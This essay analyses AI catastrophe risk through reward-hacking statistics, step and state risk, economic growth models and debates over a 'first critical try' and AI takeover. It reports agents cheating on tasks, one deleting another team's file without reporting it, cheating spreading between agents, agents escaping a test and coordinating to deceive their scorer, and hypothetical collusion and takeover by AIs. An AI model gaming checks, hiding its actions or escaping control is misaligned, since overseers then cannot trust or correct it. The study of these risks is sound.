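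The security startup Gray Swan has since found that models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a reward hacking test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. Depending on the model, the agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) cheated in 0.8 to 62.8 per cent of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

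| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of 0.8 and 62.8 per cent should not be used as the probability of catastrophe in the formula for cumulative risk, because cheating can be as minor as deleting a colleague's file. Touzet and colleagues similarly treat tests of what models can do as inputs to a risk estimate, not as the estimate itself. Estimating the risk of catastrophe from cheating rates would also require knowing how often a model has the chance to do something disastrous, whether it would take that chance, and whether anyone could stop it.

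Cheating may still help predict worse behaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such a model is likely to cause more trouble when the stakes are higher. This view has some experimental support, since Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to behave in more seriously misaligned ways. But nobody knows how to convert a rate of cheating into a rate of more serious misbehaviour.

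The tracker is more useful as evidence about common cause, and its results look more like a set of separate weaknesses than a single defect. Cheating rates range from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent, and they should be much closer together if one shared flaw fully determined them. The spread suggests that differences between models, such as how their developers train them or try to correct them, matter a great deal. The ranking also changes with the type of test. Google's newest models did worse than those of OpenAI and Anthropic on cheating, but they were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

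Models from the same developer seem to share traits. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the four lowest to OpenAI's. Developers also reuse safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 protections like Fable's, which pass cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model, so a gap in that arrangement could affect both. Suppose 100 models come from five developers, and each developer has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw that runs through all its models. The cumulative risk is then about 5 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if each model had its own independent 1 per cent chance.

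The results also give some support to the idea that developers learn. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, and Opus 5.5, which came out two months later, cheated in 4.1 per cent. The estimates are imprecise, but even the top of the range for Opus 5.5 (1.2 to 7.8 per cent) is well below the older model's score. But a lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk. The Decoder reports that AISI warned the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. For example, if each new model misbehaved half as often as the last, but each instance was four times as likely to be catastrophic, the risk of catastrophe would double with each new model.

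Failures can also spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still did. The effect persisted when agents moved to a new problem with no record of other agents' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

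Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Among agents with a neighbour that cheated, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Calculating the network's risk as if each agent had an independent 2 per cent chance of failure would be a serious mistake.

Something similar happened outside a planned experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Counting them as 1,200 independent draws would make little sense, because they were sharing ideas about how to cheat.

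## Does the danger come from each new model or from each month of use?

Counting each release as one draw gives a model used for a week the same weight as a model used for three years. This is reasonable if all the danger comes from the decision to build or release a model, but not if the danger lasts as long as people keep using it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the first kind of danger step risk and the second state risk.

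### Step risk and state risk

A step risk comes with moving to a new state, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The feared ignition of the atmosphere at the Trinity test was a step risk. It came with the first explosion, and spending another year building the same bomb would not have changed the physics. Training a model much stronger than any before it is a similar step, if the main worry is that the model will be both able and willing to overpower humanity.

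A state risk accumulates for as long as a state lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. Unless people learn to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. In AI, each month that a company keeps a dangerous model on its servers gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. If the model is in use, it also has more chances to do harm.

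The same article describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of step risk. It also suggests that most existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) comes from steps, because most of it is man-made. That inference is hasty, because nuclear weapons are man-made, yet they create a risk of war every year that the stockpiles exist.

The plain urn metaphor covers only step risk. Drawing a ball may cause harm, but balls already drawn cause no further harm, however long they stay out of the urn. Bostrom's own stories include state risk as well. In "easy nukes", Szilard's discovery is a step that puts the world into a new state, and the bombings that follow come from the risk of being in that state.

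### How hazard adds up over time

If both kinds of risk exist, it isn't obvious whether people should hurry or slow down. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines this question for technology in general. Earlier economists had mostly compared progress with a standstill they assumed to be perfectly safe. The paper drops that assumption and concludes that the lowest-risk rate of progress is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

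They begin with the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Imagine dividing a century into very short slices. The chance of surviving each slice is 1 minus the hazard rate times the length of the slice, and the chance of surviving the century is the product of all these numbers, just as it is for separate draws. As the slices shrink, the product approaches a simple expression:

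survival probability = e^(−total hazard)

Total hazard is the hazard rate added up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it "cumulative risk", but it isn't a probability and can be greater than 1. A total hazard of 0.1 gives a 9.5 per cent probability of catastrophe, 1 gives 63 per cent, and 3 gives 95 per cent.

Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the total hazard over all time is finite, so a constant hazard rate, however low, only postpones catastrophe. At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 37 per cent chance of surviving a millennium, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten millennia. If the rate started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, total hazard would never exceed about 0.14, and humanity would have an 87 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

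### Why a standstill may not be safe

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on which technologies people have, so that all the risk is state risk. Civilization must pass through three stages of 20 years each. The hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year in the first stage, 0.5 per cent in the second and 0.1 per cent in the third, after which it is practically zero. The total hazard is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.02, or 0.14, which gives a 13 per cent risk of catastrophe.

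If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts only ten years, so total hazard halves to 0.07 and the risk falls to about 7 per cent. People would leave the dangerous stage sooner, but they would also see the danger jump fivefold after ten years instead of twenty, and they could easily conclude that faster progress was making the world less safe.

If people instead stopped for good in the first stage, they would avoid the second stage, but the hazard rate would stay at 0.1 per cent. After 140 years, total hazard would pass 0.14 and keep rising. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then, but people would have to live again through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century. If this happened enough times, one of the replays would presumably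 end in catastrophe.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that the argument for speeding through may fail if the peak of danger is high enough, as it might be for AGI. If we raise the hazard rate in the second stage to 5 per cent a year, the risk is 65 per cent at the normal pace and 41 per cent at double speed, so going faster is still safer than keeping to the normal pace. But people who stopped in the first stage would take 1,040 years to build up as much hazard as people who carried on at the normal pace, and they could spend some of that time looking for a safer route.

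Stopping technological progress can therefore guarantee an eventual catastrophe and still be the better choice for anyone alive today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if catastrophe is inevitable either way, faster progress can shorten civilization's life expectancy, because a society that stopped at a low level of technology might face an extremely small hazard each year.

They also have to explain why the hazard rate would fall, since later technologies won't necessarily be safer. They suggest that safety is a luxury. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the income, while rich ones gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their model, this allows long-run survival only if extra consumption loses its value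 fairly quickly as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds at least as much to people's welfare as the last, spending on safety grows too slowly and total hazard is infinite.

In a simulation that sets today's hazard rate at about 0.1 per cent a year, the rate starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving for good. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a modest acceleration may not make humanity much safer, even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that acceleration lowers the risk.

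### When speed makes no difference

The results are different for step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. They compare their model with one by the economist Charles Jones, whose 2013 draft of the article *Life and Growth* (published in 2016) describes a "Russian roulette" theory of economic growth. Each generation decides whether to do research. Research will probably produce an idea that raises consumption by a fixed percentage, but it has a small probability, π, of killing everyone in that generation. If the generation does no research, consumption stays the same and nobody dies.

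Research is worthwhile roughly as long as

growth from a success > π/(1 − π) × (value of life ÷ consumption)

For example, if a success raises consumption by 10 per cent and research carries a 1 per cent risk of death, people should continue the research until a lifetime is worth about ten times what a person consumes in it. Under many standard assumptions about preferences, the value of life rises faster than consumption, so people eventually become rich enough that more research isn't worth the risk, and they stop.

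Stopping reduces the risk in this model, but slowing down does not. Suppose scientists will eventually run 100 experiments, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 63 per cent whether they take ten years or a hundred. If they stop after 50 experiments, it is 39 per cent. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, speed alone only changes when the experiments happen.

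An earlier draft by Jones (2010) compares the economy's choice to driving "slowly and safely, or fast and recklessly". If driving twice as fast doubles the danger per hour, the total danger of the journey stays the same, because the journey takes half as long. The total rises only if the danger per hour more than doubles.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner express this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Total hazard over a fixed path is then proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. Doubling the speed halves total hazard if ζ is 0, which is pure state risk, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, as in Russian roulette, and doubles it if ζ is 2.

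There are good reasons to think that ζ could be greater than 1 for AI. If ten companies train powerful models at once, none of them can learn from the others' failures before starting. Outside experts must divide their attention among ten models, and a crisis with one model could make it harder to deal with a crisis with another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth increases step risk in cases like this, in a passage from the latest version of their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). There may then be a safest speed, beyond which going faster increases total risk, but that speed is above zero if there is any state risk.

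They also argue that good policy makes speed less dangerous. Once a society starts giving up consumption for safety, the value of ζ at which faster progress becomes harmful rises above 1, and it reaches 5 with the parameter values from their simulation. This result depends heavily on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for signs of a pandemic, which works equally well however many laboratories are open. They contrast this with safety equipment, which every laboratory needs separately. Much AI safety work is more like the equipment, since a researcher can't spend the same hours studying two companies' models.

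### Would 36 months be safer than 18?

To see how the two kinds of risk trade off, suppose developers are working towards a point where the danger ends, perhaps because they have found a reliable way to align their models. The steps along the way carry a total hazard of 0.10 however quickly developers take them, and the models already in use add 0.01 every month until developers reach that point.

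| Schedule | Step hazard | State hazard | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 36 months, no safety gain | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 37% |
| 36 months, all step hazard removed | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 30% |
| 36 months, all hazard halved | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 21% |

If developers take twice as long and learn nothing, the probability of catastrophe rises from 24 to 37 per cent. If the extra time halves both kinds of hazard, it falls to 21 per cent. The slower schedule is safer if the extra time reduces both by more than about 39 per cent.

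With these numbers, the delay would increase the total risk even if developers used the extra 18 months to eliminate the step hazard, because the models already in use would add more risk than that removed. A delay would have to make those models safer too, for example through better security or closer monitoring. But if the monthly hazard were 0.001 instead of 0.01, halving the step hazard alone would make 36 months safer than 18, with a risk of about 8 per cent compared with 11.

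If the step hazard grew with speed, from 0.10 over 18 months to 0.20 over nine, the safest schedule would be a little over 13 months. A faster schedule would raise the step hazard by more than it lowered the state hazard, and a slower one would raise the state hazard by more than it lowered the step hazard.

A simpler rule for timing a single dangerous launch, which Bostrom attributes to a 2021 model by Binder, is to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose another year of work would cut the risk of the launch from 10 per cent to 9. The chance of success would rise from 90 per cent to 91, a proportional gain of about 1.1 per cent. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of some other catastrophe during the year is lower than that. In Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient, the disease is the state risk and the operation is the step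 risk.

### Does the risk from a deployed model compound?

To apply any of this to misaligned AI, we need to know how much of the danger comes from each new model and how much from each month of use.

Some people think that a powerful model's motives are either dangerous or not, so humanity takes the risk once. Dangerous motives will lead to disaster when the model has enough influence, but if the motives aren't dangerous, another year of use adds no risk. People with this view can also argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. An AI with good motives would therefore try to keep them, and we shouldn't expect its values to change a little every day.

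This doesn't imply that a disaster would happen on the first day. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of having dangerous motives and, if it has them, a 20 per cent chance each month of finding an opportunity to act on them. The next table compares this with a model that carries a fresh 0.5 per cent risk every month.

| Months of use | Motives fixed at the start | Fresh risk every month |
|---|---|---|
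| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 60 | 5.0% | 26% |
| 120 | 5.0% | 45% |

After a year the totals are similar, but then the first levels off while the second keeps rising. Anyone who wants to show that risk compounds therefore has to show that use keeps creating new ways for things to go wrong. It isn't enough to point out that a model could cause a disaster long after its release.

An AI that improves itself by designing its own successor faces much the same alignment problem its developers faced, and it may also make mistakes. A single human decision to deploy a model could then lead to a series of steps that no human chooses. Developers also keep training models after release, and each update could introduce a new fault. These are strictly step risks, but if updates arrive every month, the risks accumulate over time much like a state risk.

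A model might also behave well in nearly every situation but have a flaw that only a very unusual one would trigger. This flaw could be dangerous even if the model never changed, because longer and wider use makes it more likely that somebody will put the model in that situation. A third argument is that language models usually choose their words partly at random. If one response in ten billion were catastrophic and a model gave a billion responses a day, the risk would be nearly 10 per cent a day.

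The argument from randomness is the weakest of these, because hardly any single response could destroy civilization. A takeover would probably require a long series of actions, and a model that took one bizarre action by chance might well act normally on the next. The main exception is that models read their own earlier output, so one strange action could make further ones more likely.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour can change during use without new training. In Vaid's experiments, seeing a teammate's cheat accepted made agents more likely to cheat, even on later problems. Cheating on a task is very different from trying to overpower humanity, and the tendency to copy a successful cheat may have been in the model from the start. But a model's motives are unlikely to fully explain its behaviour if that behaviour depends this much on what the model has recently seen.

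Economists have also modelled AI as a continuing danger. Clancy's *When technology goes bad* describes a hypothetical example by Jones in which AI raises growth in income per person from 2 to 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent risk each year that it kills everyone. If people value each proportional increase in income equally, their best choice would be to run the AI for 40 years. Their income would grow more than fiftyfold, but there would be a one in three chance that the AI killed everyone.

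This looks like state risk, because the danger depends on how many years people run the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless treat Jones's AI model as a form of Russian roulette, in which each proportional gain in technology carries the same danger. The two readings give different results if the AI makes people rich twice as fast, so that they become fifty times richer in only 20 years. If the danger comes with the gains, the yearly risk would also double, and the total chance of death would still be one in three. If it comes with time, the yearly risk would stay the same, and the total would fall to 18 per cent.

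*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a more pessimistic model of a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one variant, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth in consumption raises it by the same amount every year. In another, it rises towards a ceiling. Since the hazard rate never falls towards zero in either variant, the total hazard over time is infinite and humanity can't survive indefinitely.

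The case for a one-time risk is most convincing for a single AI that is extremely capable, has stable goals and can protect them. It fits current models less well, because developers keep updating and replacing them and users keep putting them in new situations. Even for the stable AI, the claim that its goals would last is a theoretical prediction. Bostrom's life-expectancy figures show how much a small yearly risk after launch would matter.

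### When some technologies speed up more than others

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed applies to an acceleration of all technology together. They say their basic result depends on this, and they give an example of how it can fail. Suppose technology makes the world more dangerous as it advances, while policies and protective tools reduce the danger on a fixed timetable. If technology advances slowly, total hazard is finite and humanity may survive, but at a faster rate total hazard becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI companies could create a similar problem by training new models twice as fast if researchers still needed just as many months to find the flaws in each one.

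The order in which technologies arrive also matters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and puts the combined risk this century from engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers at about 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for AI. If superintelligent AI came first and went well, it might protect humanity from the other dangers, so people would face only the 10 per cent risk. If it came last, they would face both, for a total of about 18 per cent. But bringing AI forward leaves less time to work on alignment, and if that raised the risk from AI above 18 per cent, total risk would be higher than if AI came last. The paper favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, as Bostrom does.

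Another weakness of the model is that it assumes good policy. Carl Shulman criticised an early version on this point, in a passage quoted in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that fear of falling behind or being conquered can lead countries to spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. This is close to Bostrom's worry about the semi-anarchic default condition, and it is a serious problem for the idea that wealth will bring safety. Rich AI companies with rich competitors may still decide that waiting is too risky. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion, and say their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

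Their warning about stagnation also doesn't apply directly to a pause in AI development, because the standstill in their model is a permanent halt to all technological progress. If governments temporarily stopped only the largest training runs, people could still work on vaccines, computer security and alignment. The pause would reduce risk if that work removed more hazard than the models already in use added in the meantime.

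## Is there one deployment on which everything depends?

If a single deployment carries most of the danger, the number of models developers release and the time each stays in use matter much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for years that humanity will face such a deployment. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, brought the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

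### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first time that people could not recover from a failure of alignment. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky applies the phrase to the first time people run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. His bar for success is low, since he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. He writes that researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He expects failure because they don't have that textbook and won't get a second attempt.

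Having only one attempt is more frightening because developers can't rehearse it. Training depends on scoring what a model does, and operators killed by an AI could not score what it did. Developers therefore have to train at a safe level of ability and hope that good behaviour carries over to a dangerous level.

Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only once AI is capable enough to be dangerous. For example, an AI that can't defeat its developers has little to gain from planning to. His main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and for most of prehistory people's desires served that end fairly well. Then technology advanced quickly, people invented contraception, and their desires no longer served that end well. This is only one case, and natural selection, unlike an AI company, can't notice a problem and intervene.

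*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to choosing a dictator. You might first make your colleague Bob the mock dictator of a town, to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could instead trick a weak AI into believing that it has a chance to take over, but that would test only an AI stupid enough to be fooled.

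Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens who will give humanity great wealth for making a delivery to another star, but will destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's mechanics would have an enormous record of correct predictions. They would still fail, because the theory breaks down near the speed of light, and their only warnings would be small anomalies such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The example shows that a long record of success can't guarantee success in new conditions. Yet Newton's mechanics was good enough to get astronauts to the Moon, which was also new, and the example leaves open how new the conditions will be for AI.

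### Water bottles and Moon landings

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries to work out what is special about the AI case. He uses the Moon landing as an example of a complex task that people got right the first time. A failure can also be fatal without being likely. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because a drinker who is poisoned won't get to learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about it because poison is very unlikely.

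Carlsmith thinks the Moon landing succeeded because engineers could first learn from lower-stakes work that was similar enough to the real thing. He thinks the core worry about AI is that developers can't do the same. That claim is separate from the claim that failure would be fatal, and it needs its own evidence. Developers can still learn from failures that people survive, including an AI's unsuccessful attempt to take over.

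Carlsmith adds that a developer may survive a risky try without any special skill. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model is only pretending to be aligned. If this kind of training never produces such pretence, the model is safe whatever the developer does, and the 10 per cent reflects only the developer's ignorance. Carlsmith still considers going ahead on those odds extremely scary.

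*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* makes a more optimistic comparison with bridge building, where engineers don't need to build the same bridge a hundred times to know it is safe, as long as the blueprints are good enough. A commenter replies that several of the space probes described in Yudkowsky and Soares's book failed despite brilliant engineers and huge budgets. Bridge builders also have a well-tested theory of how much weight steel can bear. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a model will do when it gains new options, so they can't yet rely on blueprints as much.

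### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage, which involve very different numbers of draws.

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. Copies of a model that share a goal count as a single AI. One draw is enough for a takeover in this case, because only one system has to be willing. Carlsmith thinks people should try to avoid ever creating an AI with this advantage, and may be able to do so by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI. This would be difficult if an AI could rapidly copy or improve itself, or if it began far ahead of its competitors.

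A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if its members could take over together and are able to coordinate. Suppose a takeover would require the AIs of five companies to act together. Humanity is safe from a takeover after the first four deployments but not after the fifth, even if the fifth model is the weakest. The fifth deployment is still decisive, but nobody could tell by examining that model alone.

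Carlsmith expects this situation to be harder to avoid. People may need a superintelligent AI to defend their computers against another one, and the defender could then join the attacker. People could reduce the danger by relying more on ordinary software and human work, or by cutting off the channels through which AIs could conspire. He doubts that cutting off these channels would work for long against highly superintelligent systems.

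Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave humanity out. In one of his examples, an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips has to check the designs of another that secretly wants to make staples. The designer can offer the checker half the universe in return for approving a dangerous design. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any scheme for making AIs police each other would also have to work the first time it mattered.

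A takeover that needs five AI systems to cooperate can happen only if all five are willing. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being willing, the chance that all five were would be about 0.03 per cent. If one flaw in a shared training method determined whether they were all willing, the chance would be 20 per cent. The safety of having many AIs therefore depends heavily on whether their failures have a common cause.

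The other two kinds involve many draws and don't require coordination. In a short-term correlation advantage, humanity would lose control if enough AIs separately sought power within a short period. In a long-term correlation advantage, the same would happen even if their attempts were spread over a long period. Carlsmith considers the short-term kind even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, because stopping AIs from communicating doesn't remove it. The long-term kind is easier to avoid than the short-term kind, since people have more time to notice and correct each failure.

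A small example shows how much correction matters. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 5 per cent chance every month of starting to seek power, and humanity loses control if five are seeking power in the same month. If people always fix every such AI by the end of the month, the chance of losing control over a year is less than 0.1 per cent. If they never fix any, the chance is about 52 per cent.

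Now suppose people fix every problem promptly, but there is also a 1 per cent chance each month of a crisis in which each AI has a 50 per cent chance of seeking power. The yearly risk rises to about 7 per cent. Carlsmith gives wars and natural disasters as examples of crises that could tempt many AIs at once. One AI's attempt could also create such a crisis if others saw a chance to join in.

Even a unilateral advantage might develop over several models rather than arrive with one. Carlsmith notes that there could be a succession of AIs, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried to take over. Imagine four models whose attempts would succeed with probabilities of 1, 10, 50 and 95 per cent. Each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being willing to try, and developers retire each model before they use the next. If every willing model tries, and developers continue after failed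 attempts, the cumulative risk is about 29 per cent, with more than nine tenths of it coming from the last two models.

In that case there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one of the first two models tries to take over, and the attempt would probably fail and serve as a warning. But if willing models wait until their odds are at least even, the first two give no warning, and the cumulative risk is still about 27 per cent. A comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI with only a 10 per cent chance of success might try anyway, because it expects later AIs to be more powerful. It adds that people would learn something from this, but an AI with a 95 per cent chance would still be in a significantly new situation.

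### First try or last try?

Some critics think the word "first" is misleading. Fairly general AI systems already exist and have not been able to overpower humanity. If AI abilities keep growing in small steps, developers will have tried to align many systems before they build one that could take over. If that system destroys humanity, the attempt to align it would be better described as the last try. AI systems would also have done much of the research behind that attempt, so it would be only partly humanity's.

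Clara Collier makes a related objection in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier argues that developers will have "more than one shot at the goal" if progress is continuous, even if it's fairly fast. In Collier's view, Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on AI leaping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, and their book barely argues that it will. A review in Lawfare similarly lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three open questions on which their thesis depends.

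*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that gradual progress gives developers practice at easier tasks, not extra attempts at the hard one. If astronomers discovered an asteroid that would soon hit Earth, past space missions would help engineers deflect it, but the engineers would still have only one chance. Similarly, a weak AI that fails to take over gives its developers useful information, but no experience with an AI that could succeed. The dangerous AI might also be the first to scheme seriously, since scheming would do little for a weaker one. The essay treats this last point as uncertain, and its argument doesn't depend on it.

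Much of this dispute is about what counts as a shot. *Contra Collier on IABIED* is right that practice doesn't add attempts at the decisive task. Its argument also doesn't require a sudden leap in ability, since an AI that improves gradually could still reach a point where it can escape for the first time. But practice can make the one attempt much more likely to succeed. Engineers who had deflected fifty harmless asteroids would have good reason to be confident about deflecting a dangerous one. Collier's hope depends on lessons from weaker models carrying over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster requires that some essential lessons don't carry over, and having only one shot doesn't establish that.

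### Does fast progress leave only a few draws?

The number of practice draws depends on how much ability grows from one model to the next. Suppose an AI that could take over is a year of progress, at the historical pace, beyond one that clearly couldn't. A developer that builds a model every two months will build about six on the way. If progress is twice as fast, it will build only three on the same schedule. If it also builds models twice as often, it will still build six, but it will have one month to study each instead of two. At ten times the historical pace, the year of progress takes about five weeks, so a developer on the two-month schedule could go from a model that clearly couldn't take over to one that could, with no models in between.

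Progress could speed up this much if AI takes over AI research, and the evidence from late 2026 on how far this has gone is mixed. OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

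These are large gains for seven months, but people still have a lot to do. An agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time would complete five such tasks in a row only about 2 per cent of the time, if its results were independent and nobody corrected its mistakes. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

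Google DeepMind found even less sign of a takeoff. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless things changed quickly after October or Kavukcuoglu was counting any help from AI as self-improvement, even when people closely supervised it.

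The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

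The most important evidence Lifland and colleagues cite is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, which means that what used to be a year's progress could take anywhere from about nine months to four. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had put the chance of such a large effect from AI at less than 4 per cent. They were right to change their forecast in response to surprising evidence, but it relies so heavily on one rough estimate that it could change again.

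Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that such forecasts are far too aggressive. It compares forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability with the length it completes in real work. Extrapolations from benchmarks give tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI Futures Project's original scenario, *AI 2027*, gives tasks more than 100 times as long as either company's.

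Naam's comparison is good evidence that agents can't yet be left alone with long projects. It's weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because an agent that needs frequent help can still save its supervisors a lot of time. METR's estimate is also about Anthropic, so it could be right even if Google's progress was steady. So nobody can be confident that many draws remain. Developers may also struggle to tell how many are left, because the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

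Automated research could also make the decisive draw happen earlier. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. Yudkowsky's list of critical systems also includes an AI that can't yet overpower humanity but can improve itself until it can. The decisive deployment could then come when a company lets an AI run its research, without any public launch and months before anyone builds a superintelligence.

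### Would one success end the danger?

Yudkowsky thinks that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. If each of the six ran an independent 10 per cent risk, the cumulative risk would be 47 per cent, and most of it would come after the leader's success.

A developer can't solve this by building something weak and harmless. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He thinks the first developer to succeed must use its AI for a "pivotal" act that prevents others from building a misaligned one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. Deploying an AI that powerful would itself be a very dangerous draw.

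Later deployments could be much safer than the first if they use the same solution. Suppose the main uncertainty was whether a training method works on very capable AI. If the leading developer shows that it does, developers who then adopt the method face little of the original risk. They would still face risks from their own mistakes, and other developers might not adopt the method.

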